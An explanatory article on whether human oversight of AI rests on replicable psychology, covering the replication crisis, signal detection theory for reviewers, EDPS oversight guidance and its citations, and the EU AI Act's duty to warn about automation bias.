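# Does human oversight of AI rest on psychology that failed to replicate?

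## Human oversight and the replication crisis

Laws and official guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) often require a person to check an automated system's decisions. Each requirement depends on a claim about how people behave, such as that they notice errors or speak up when they disagree with a machine. Many of these claims come from experimental psychology, and since about 2011 psychologists have learned that a large share of their published findings do not replicate. An oversight rule that depends on one of those findings may not work as its drafters intended.

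In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends mandatory "cool-down" periods for staff who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions about an automated system's outputs. This works as intended only if people's judgement gets worse over a run of such decisions and recovers after a pause. One well-known explanation for the decline is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control drains a limited resource, but tests by many laboratories gave it little support. People also get tired for other reasons, so those results do not settle whether cool-down periods help.

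Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system, judges its outputs and can overrule or stop it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) uses nearly this definition, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024). The term "reviewer" here covers anyone in this role, including people called operators, overseers or humans in the loop. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every automated refusal of a benefit is a reviewer, but EDPS calls oversight effective only when it has a real positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on whether human oversight works as mixed, and note that remedies such as training reviewers or showing them the system's confidence scores help inconsistently.

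### The 2015 replication project

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether its result returns. Psychologists rarely ran close replications before 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine experiments that appeared to show people sensing future events. Independent teams could not reproduce them. Around the same time another psychologist, Diederik Stapel, admitted to fabricating data. Both episodes appear in *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, a review of the reforms that followed, as early events in what people now call the replication crisis. Bem's case pointed to a problem in ordinary practice. A researcher who can decide afterwards which participants to drop, or which of several outcomes to report, will find a "statistically significant" result fairly often even where no effect exists. (A result counts as significant, by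 convention, if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.)

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, tried to measure how widespread replication failures were in psychology. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 volumes of three leading psychology journals. They used the original materials when available and sent their plans to the original researchers for comment before collecting data.

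Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. When the studies were repeated, only 35 of those 97 effects (36%) were significant and in the same direction. The replications were large enough that about 89 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and accurately measured. The average effect fell by about half, from a correlation of 0.403 to 0.197, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

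Replication rates varied by field. In cognitive psychology, which covers topics such as attention and memory, half of the effects replicated (21 of 42), compared with a quarter in social psychology (14 of 55). Oversight measures draw on both fields. But the field by itself is a poor guide, because the strength of the original evidence also predicted success. Of the original results that easily met the threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.001), 63% replicated, compared with two of the 11 that barely met it. Surprising findings also replicated less often.

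A newer and broader test found a somewhat higher replication rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Their work was part of a programme that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). About 49% of the papers replicated, and the figure for psychology alone was also 49%. The rise from 36% does not show progress, because the two projects drew on different journals and years. The rate also depends heavily on how success is defined, and Tyner and colleagues got rates from 29% to 75% using 13 different definitions. Effects shrank at least as much as in 2015, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to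 0.10 in the replications.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Much of that shrinkage follows from arithmetic. Psychologists often express a result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is about 15 points, d = 0.2 means a difference of about 3 points. Tyner and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.10 in their replications, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

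Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2 and a researcher compares two groups of 20 people. Groups that small differ a lot by chance. The standard error of the measured difference, which is its typical distance from the truth, is about √(2/20), or 0.32. To be significant, the difference has to exceed about 2.02 standard errors, or 0.64. A study that measured the effect as exactly 0.2 would therefore count as a failure, because its result would not be significant.

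Fewer than one in ten such studies will reach significance. Significant results in the right direction will overstate the effect by a factor of at least 3.2, and they will average close to 0.8, about four times the true effect. Roughly one in twenty significant results will point in the wrong direction. With 400 people per group, an estimated effect of 0.14 is enough for significance, and about four in five studies will reach it.

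The exaggeration would do little harm if every study were published, because the low estimates would balance the high ones. Publication bias, the greater chance that positive results get published, removes the low ones. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* states that over five decades, more than 90% of published psychology studies reported support for their hypothesis. Studies of small effects with 20 people per group cannot succeed that often. Either many failed attempts went unpublished or researchers adjusted their analyses until something worked, and probably both happened. Averaging the published studies therefore still gives an inflated estimate.

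Tyner and colleagues list other causes: unreliable measurement, weak quality control and a research culture that rewards novelty over correction. They also point out that some decline should be expected when only positive results are selected for repetition, because this favours studies in which chance inflated the results.

### The walking-speed experiment

The best-known study that failed to replicate in the crisis tested social priming, the claim that an incidental cue, such as a word or picture, changes later social behaviour without the person noticing. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996), students rearranged scrambled words into sentences, believing this was a test of language ability. Some students were given words related to old age. An assistant with a stopwatch timed the students as they left down the hallway, and those who had seen the old-age words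 walked more slowly.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), an analysis on a blog about replication, puts the two effects at d = 1.04 and d = 0.79, which is very large for the effect of a few words. With 15 people per group, a difference has to exceed about d = 0.75 to reach significance, so these experiments could only have produced significant results if the measured effects were very large.

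In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the study in Brussels with 120 students. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and put the word task in envelopes that the students opened themselves, so the experimenters would not know who got which version. The primed students took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor and the others took 6.39. The difference was in the opposite direction from the original finding and well within the range of chance.

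The team then tested whether experimenters' expectations could have produced the original result. They recruited ten new experimenters, told half of them that primed students would walk slower and the other half that primed students would walk faster, and let them see which students had read the old-age words. When experimenters expected primed students to be slower, the infrared sensors showed that they were, at 6.95 seconds against 6.52 for the rest. When experimenters expected them to be faster, the sensors showed no real difference (6.07 against 6.01), but the experimenters' own stopwatch times were faster for primed students. The hand timing therefore partly reflected what the experimenters expected. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words alone were not enough to produce the effect and that the experimenters' behaviour had to point the same way. This second experiment had only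 50 participants, so the caution about small studies also applies to it.

Bargh objected that Doyen's team had used too many old-age words, or that Belgians might not link age with slowness. He also maintained that his own experimenters had not known which students were in which group. If so, their expectations cannot explain the 1996 result, though luck still might. Replication Index pooled 12 studies of the effect available by 2012, corrected for publication bias, and estimated d = 0.42, with uncertainty ranging from just below zero to 0.71. Even if the true effect were 0.42, each of Bargh's two experiments had only about a 20% chance of reaching significance, and the chance of both doing so was about 4%.

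The same analysis found earlier failures that nobody had reported as failures. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues found nonsignificant effects of 0.25 and 0.29 in two experiments, but their paper emphasized a different effect, so the work entered the literature as a success for priming. In a later meta-analysis of many kinds of priming studies, the preregistered studies averaged d = 0.02. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists two failed replications of the 1996 study.

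None of this proves that old-age words have no effect on walking. The averages that Doyen and colleagues published imply an effect of about −0.07, with a range of uncertainty from roughly −0.43 to 0.29. That range excludes anything like 1.04 or 0.79. It includes a slowing of 0.2 and a speeding-up of similar size, but there is no reason here to believe in either. A failed replication takes away support for a claim without establishing the opposite. After 100 replications, the Open Science Collaboration said it had not proved any of the effects true or false.

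An oversight rule whose supporting study fails to replicate loses one reason for confidence but may still work. Successful replication also has limits, because the original study and its repeat can use the same faulty measure and support the same wrong interpretation.

### Describing what a reviewer catches

Testing an oversight measure requires a way to describe how well reviewers do with and without it. Psychologists have used signal detection theory for this kind of problem since the 1960s. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach to monitoring.

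Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Objecting to a correct output is a false alarm. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer objects to. These numbers depend on how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and, separately, on how readily the reviewer objects.

Sensitivity is the ability to tell errors from correct outputs. Imagine that every output gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. In practice one calculates it as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. (It resembles the effect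 size d but describes a person's performance on a task.)

The criterion is how much suspicion a reviewer needs before objecting. The three invented reviewers below each check 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | All objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | midway between the curves | 69 | 31 | 278 | 347 |
| B | 1 | reluctant to object | 31 | 69 | 60 | 91 |
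| C | 2 | midway between the curves | 84 | 16 | 143 | 227 |

A and B are equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. B catches fewer than half as many errors only because B needs stronger evidence before objecting. An instruction to be more suspicious could turn B into A, who would catch 38 more errors but raise 218 more false alarms. Only improving what the reviewer can see or understand, such as through better information or more expertise, could turn B into C. C catches more errors than A but objects less often, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight quality unless someone also knows which outputs were wrong.

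A reviewer can be right to be reluctant to object, because the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the table, one output in ten is wrong. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the midway criterion is best.

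*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an automated detector does best with two criteria, objecting more readily when the system has raised an alarm and less readily when it has not. Some deference to a machine is therefore sensible. Deference is harmful in automation bias, where people follow the system's advice, or take the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong, even though the available evidence shows otherwise.

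### Two questions about each measure

How much a failed replication matters to an oversight measure depends first on how the measure relies on the finding. Some measures work only if the finding is true. Having an agency's reviewers read a short ethics reminder before each shift, for example, helps only if moral reminders change what people do afterwards. In other cases, the finding explains why a measure should work, but another explanation could replace it. Ego depletion is one explanation for why cool-down periods should work, but they require only that breaks improve later judgement, for whatever reason. A finding may also serve only as an illustration. A training manual might open with the walking-speed study to show that people overlook influences on their own behaviour, then recommend that auditors check one decision in ten. Removing the study would not weaken the recommendation.

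The other question is how well the finding has held up. Four grades cover the cases.

| Grade | What the evidence looks like |
|---|---|
| Well replicated | Independent repeats, including large ones with plans fixed in advance, keep finding the effect |
| Mixed | Some good repeats find the effect and others do not, or it returns much smaller |
| Failed | Large repeats with plans fixed in advance find an effect close to zero |
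| Untested in oversight work | Nobody has measured the effect in people who review automated outputs |

The most informative evidence is usually a multi-lab replication, in which many laboratories run the same study under a plan fixed in advance, because the sample is large and the laboratories commit to reporting whatever they find. Social priming effects like the one on walking speed get the grade "failed". The "untested" grade can be combined with any other grade, and it probably applies often. An effect can replicate reliably among students pressing keys in a laboratory while nobody knows its size among loan officers or content moderators.

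The worst case is an oversight measure that depends on a finding that failed to replicate. But even strong evidence for an effect does not show that a remedy for it works. Automation bias has held up much better than priming, yet a duty to warn reviewers about it helps only if warned reviewers resist the bias better, and that claim has to be assessed separately.

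## What the European guidance on oversight cites

The references in official guidance on oversight are the natural place to check whether it relies on studies like the walking-speed experiment. The EDPS guidance is a good example to examine because it is recent and detailed, and because the EDPS is a regulator with a growing role in AI. Its plans for 2026 and 2027 explain that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires it to assess certain high-risk AI systems that EU institutions intend to put into service (EDPS, 2026). It will also take part in market surveillance of those systems.

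### A briefing and a checklist

In September 2025 EDPS published a briefing on human oversight in its TechDispatch series. The briefing covers twelve common assumptions that EDPS considers wrong or too optimistic, for example that automation does not influence human judgement, or that people and machines work better together than either does alone. EDPS describes a real case for ten of them, usually a failure, and experiments for the other two. One of the cases is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients, often without proper review by staff. In the rest of the briefing EDPS recommends remedies and writes that the design of oversight "must be driven by empirical evidence".

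The checklist followed in May 2026, with about 40 items under 15 headings. EU institutions can use it to assess their own oversight, though EDPS did not design it as a formal compliance test. Some items, including bias training and a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, apply to any system whose outputs may affect individuals. Others, such as cool-down periods, apply only where staff supervise a system and have the authority to intervene. Most items are a single sentence, such as "Operators are rotated across tasks to avoid habituation".

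### The research behind the TechDispatch

The TechDispatch's bibliography has 30 entries. They can reasonably be sorted as follows, though a few could go in more than one category.

| Type of source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Law, policy, ethics and social theory | 14 |
| Experiments on people using AI, including one survey of such experiments | 6 |
| Computer science, system design and frameworks for oversight | 6 |
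| Human factors (the study of how people work with machines) | 3 |
| Experimental economics | 1 |
| Social psychology | 0 |

About a third of the entries deal directly with how people behave, and nearly all of those concern people working with automated systems. The closest to social psychology is a 1999 experiment by the social psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. They studied people using an automated aid, so the experiment counts here as human factors research.

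The 56 notes contain a few more behavioural sources: a study of radiologists, an experiment on training and two publications on airport-style X-ray screening. Most of the others are definitions, legal commentary and news reports. Some are weak, such as the post on the blogging site Medium that EDPS relies on for the failures of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments.

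The bibliography and notes include no studies of social priming or ego depletion. They also omit two classics that critics have since challenged: Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, and the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. The checklist has three footnotes, one that refers to the TechDispatch and two that define terms. Judging by the citations, EDPS did not build its guidance on the findings that the replication crisis discredited.

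### Where the citations are wrong or too narrow

One note names the wrong researchers. EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists much less accurate at reading mammograms, and credits it to Yala, Lehman, Schapiro and Barzilay. But the article number and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) in the note belong to *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, and none of the four people EDPS names is among its ten authors. EDPS also calls the suggestions "AI-generated", but Dratsch and colleagues only told the radiologists that the suggestions came from an AI system, and supplied a wrong one for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test. Neither error changes the finding, but they suggest that nobody checked the note against the paper.

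EDPS writes that, according to research, direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias, but its source supports only part of that claim. The source is a small 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.

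In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the gap almost disappeared (22% against 18%), presumably because by then everyone had seen it fail. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students acted on it, and having experienced misses in training made no difference.

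Both kinds of error count as automation bias, but the training helped students notice only the faults that the aid had missed. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the pattern was reversed: students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. The 2008 result needs repeating, because the analysis included only 23 students. If it holds, training with the checklist's "known failure cases" would need to cover each way a system can fail.

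Two other citations fit their claims loosely. EDPS recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's, and cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human. The researchers varied the label and the quality of the advice, but did not test when to show it. EDPS also claims that a second reviewer helps catch mistakes and reduces individual bias, and cites Schikora (2011), *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*. That paper reports an economics experiment on corruption in which adding a second person made corrupt behaviour more common.

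### Two other official texts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews research on advanced AI, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its discussion of automation bias, in a section on human autonomy, cites about fifteen references, all about people using automated systems. They include several literature reviews and the mammography study, this time credited to the correct authors.

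Bengio and colleagues single out a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Employers can use the effort result when designing an oversight system. If rejecting an output means filling in a form and approving it takes one click, reviewers will probably approve more errors.

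The report comes closest to general psychology when it attributes automation bias partly to mental shortcuts and suggests that slow, deliberate thinking can counter them, but the studies it cites there are experiments with automated or AI systems. Bengio and colleagues are also more cautious about remedies than EDPS. They say that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and they only propose measures such as "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on AI. EDPS, by contrast, states as fact that inserting fake threats into X-ray screening "prevents complacency".

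The innovation lab of France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a dossier on the same subject. In it, *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) reviews mostly experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice, some of which the EDPS also cites. It cites no research on priming or ego depletion either.

People can also trust a system too little, a problem that is easy to miss in the checklist but gets more weight in the dossier. Barot describes a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to reject its forecasts in favour of human ones, even though the human forecasts had up to twice as many errors. This complicates the advice to expose reviewers to failures in training. The exposure might make them better at recognising wrong outputs, or it might make them object more often, including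 to correct ones. In signal detection terms, only the first is an increase in sensitivity. Bahner and colleagues measured how often students missed failures or followed wrong advice, which cannot fully separate the two.

Barot also offers a different reading of the Gaube experiment. The quality of the advice affected the doctors' diagnoses whether they thought it came from a human or a machine, so they may not have been deferring to AI in particular. Seeing any advice before forming their own opinion could have had the same effect. If that is right, a warning about excessive trust in machines would address the wrong cause.

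### Matching the measures to their premises

All three texts cite relevant research. However, institutions will put the list of measures into practice, and each measure has its own premise. The table shows what behavioural evidence EDPS cites, in either document, for eight items from the checklist.

| Checklist item | Premise | Behavioural source in either document |
|---|---|---|
| Training on automation bias | Reviewers who have learned about the bias follow wrong advice less often | Partial: Bahner and colleagues tested experience of failures, not lessons about bias |
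| A second reviewer for high-stakes decisions | A second person catches errors that the first one missed | Yes, but Schikora studied corruption, and the result was unfavourable |
| Rotation across tasks | Reviewers check less carefully once a task is routine, and changing tasks restores their attention | None |
| A maximum workload per shift | Reviewers miss more errors when they have too many cases | None on workload limits |
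| Cool-down periods | Judgement gets worse over a run of demanding decisions and recovers after a pause | None |
| Injected anomalies | Occasional test errors keep reviewers alert enough to catch real ones | Yes: two publications on fake threats in X-ray screening |
| Confidence scores | The scores are reliable, and reviewers check more carefully when a score is low | None |
| Authority to stop the system | Reviewers who can stop the system without reprisal will do so when they should | None that tests it |

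Five of the eight measures have no behavioural source of their own, though some have a related one. For rotation, the EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit the terms of people who supervise AI or rotate them between posts, but his purpose is to keep them impartial, which has little to do with habituation. For workload, the EDPS cites a chapter on aviation by Mary Cummings, which discusses automation bias under time pressure. After discussing the mammography study, the TechDispatch mentions confidence scores as a possible remedy. In an article on the study from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch similarly suggests showing users the probability of each output, but the experiment did not test this. Barot warns that confidence scores are not always reliable, even when the output is correct.

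Much of the cited evidence documents a problem without showing that the recommended measures would solve it, so a sound bibliography does not establish that the guidance is sound. The real cases in the TechDispatch have the same limitation. Most were included because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often oversight succeeds, or whether a workload limit or a rotation scheme would have prevented the failure.

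A missing source also makes a premise harder to correct. EDPS gives two aims for cool-down periods, sustained judgement and staff well-being, but does not explain why judgement would decline without them. If EDPS had cited an ego depletion study, a critic could point to the failed replications and ask for a better reason.

A search of the references would not find every claim that resembles the discredited research. In the TechDispatch, EDPS remarks, without citing a source, that even the colours of a display can make a reviewer accept a decision hastily. This is the closest claim to social priming in either document.

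A point can be sound even if EDPS cites no source for it. EDPS calls the decline in vigilance when errors are rare "well-documented" without a citation, but human factors researchers have studied it for decades. No experiment is needed to show that reviewers need the authority to stop a system, since without it they cannot stop one however alert they are. Whether they will use that authority is a question about behaviour, and the TechDispatch describes a discouraging experiment on hiring and lending decisions, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

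## The EU AI Act's duty to warn about automation bias

The EDPS checklist recommends training reviewers about automation bias, but institutions can skip this. The AI Act legally requires awareness of the bias for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help doctors read scans. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names, and they found little in its drafting history to explain why.

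### What the Act requires, and from when

Article 14(4)(b) of the Act applies to an AI system's provider, roughly the company that develops and sells it, rather than its deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables reviewers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The provision emphasises systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

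The Act's provision on automation bias does not mention warnings or prescribe any other method. A paragraph in the user manual is just the easiest thing a provider could offer as proof of compliance. Other items in the same list require that reviewers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. All the items apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

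No provider has to comply yet. The duty would have started to apply to many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education, hiring or asylum decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The later date would normally apply to software that reads mammograms.

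Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company could therefore start selling a CV-screening tool to private employers in November 2027 and never have to warn those employers' staff about automation bias, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

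The same regulation weakened the broader duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures that support this understanding, partly because the EU considered the old duty too heavy for small companies.

### Providers control only some of the causes

Psychologists link automation bias to many things besides the system itself. Laux and Ruschemeier's list includes the reviewer's tiredness, conscientiousness, training and accountability for the outcome, as well as interface design, workload and task difficulty. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but has little influence over the rest. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system whose manual explains automation bias clearly, then gives each loan officer 200 applications a day. The provider has done what the Act asks,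 but the officers will probably still accept most scores without much thought.

Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that deployers must also make reviewers aware of the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. No court has had to decide the point, because neither article applies to high-risk systems yet.

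They also expect some providers to treat the duty as only a duty to notify. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 demands effective oversight, and a measure that leaves reviewers as biased as before is not effective. This reading fits the article's purpose better than its wording. A provider's lawyers would surely argue that enabling someone to remain aware of a bias is a weaker requirement than reducing it, and they would be right.

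Under a stricter duty, a provider that fears a fine could design its system to label more outputs as doubtful, so that reviewers reject more of them. Some of the rejected outputs would be correct. Those rejections would harm the deployer and the people whose loans or benefits depended on the outputs, while the provider would look compliant.

Enforcement will be difficult too. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision does not prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. Often it is not even certain that the decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%. A reviewer at the deployer might still look at the candidates and judge the selection fair, and it would be hard to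 prove that the reviewer deferred to the system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers learned about the bias and how quickly they approved each case.

The Act's duty to warn about automation bias also has a gap in its coverage. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. One ground is that the system does not replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". That review has little value if reviewers over-rely on the system, but the duty to make them aware of the problem does not apply because the system is not classed as high-risk.

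Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. There is still time for this, since late standards were one of the EU's reasons for the postponement. A provider that consulted the research would find very uneven evidence for three separate claims about automation bias: that wrong automated advice lowers people's accuracy, that people defer more to a machine than to another person, and that awareness of the bias reduces it.

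### Wrong advice lowers accuracy

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka and colleagues had 80 students watch a set of gauges in a simplified flight simulator and respond to certain events. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and students could catch every mistake it made by checking the gauges, which were always accurate.

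The aid sometimes gave no alert when an event occurred. Students with the aid missed about 41% of these events, compared with about 3% for students without it. Missing a problem because the system gave no alert is an error of omission. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students took the wrong action about 65% of the time. Following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to check.

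The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues tested commission errors among professionals. In it, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The first ten mammograms came with correct suggestions, and the wrong suggestions were spread among the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
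|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, though they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

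The gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study did not measure how well they would have done alone, and the right suggestions presumably raised their accuracy. If the inexperienced group would have got 70% right unaided, for instance, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 percentage points rather than 60, which is still a very large effect.

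A common objection is that much of the evidence on AI advice comes from crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for small payments. They lose nothing by approving a wrong answer, and checking it takes time they could spend on another paid task. They may therefore approve wrong answers because they don't care about the result, rather than because they defer to the machine. Professionals with real cases might behave quite differently.

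This view has some support. A 2025 survey of experiments found evidence of automation bias in nine and none in four, with weaker effects among experts doing realistic tasks. Counting studies is a crude method, because small studies can easily miss a real effect and the count leaves out unpublished ones. But the weaker effects among experts fit the pattern among the radiologists.

They also fit evidence from a workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a hotline for reports of child abuse, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some cases. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family and evidently used it. The paper also cites earlier research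 in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer to others for their decisions, and more when tasks were complex or time was short.

However, the objection does not explain the whole effect, because Skitka's participants were students and Dratsch's were radiologists, not crowdworkers. But neither experiment had real consequences. The radiologists' mistakes could not hurt a patient, and researchers cannot ethically attach wrong suggestions to real patients' scans as an experiment. The lack of stakes may therefore have inflated the effect in these studies too, by an amount that nobody has measured.

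The claim that wrong automated advice lowers accuracy still deserves the grade "well replicated". Different teams have found this effect over more than two decades, in tasks ranging from monitoring gauges to reading scans. Its size varies too much to apply a figure such as Skitka's 41% to a particular office.

### Do people defer more to machines than to people?

No radiologist in the mammography study received a wrong suggestion from a colleague, so the study cannot show whether they would have followed one just as readily. To find out, researchers have to give people identical advice and change only its label.

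In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version. The teachers then gave their own grades.

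When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers with the "colleague" label ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, and those with the "AI" label 1.58 points, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teacher's subject, county and other characteristics, in which the difference is 0.30 points. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out, on its own, an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the grade was too harsh.

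Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. The data on this are confusing, because Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to perceptions of the AI grader's ability but also report that teachers considered the human grader more able in both versions. They asked about these perceptions after the teachers had graded, so some teachers may have been justifying grades they had already given. If the asymmetry is real, reviewers of an automated benefits system might let wrongful refusals through more easily than wrongful payments.

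Most of the teachers' error was unrelated to AI. Even those who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade gave one almost halfway between the fair grade and the wrong one, although a list on the same page contained the information they needed to correct it. The AI label added a fifth to a third of a point to the error. The task was also unrealistic in other ways, since each teacher graded one invented exercise and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

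In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told it came from either an algorithm or an expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

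In the second experiment, however, participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more cautious.

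The label also made little difference at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it in 6.5% of cases when the advice came from AI and 6.1% when it came from a person. The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), and who changed their answers in 12.1% and 11.1% of cases. The difference between AI and human advice was not significant in either group. Differences between the types of advice were significant in the 2023 study's full survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which could detect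 much smaller effects.

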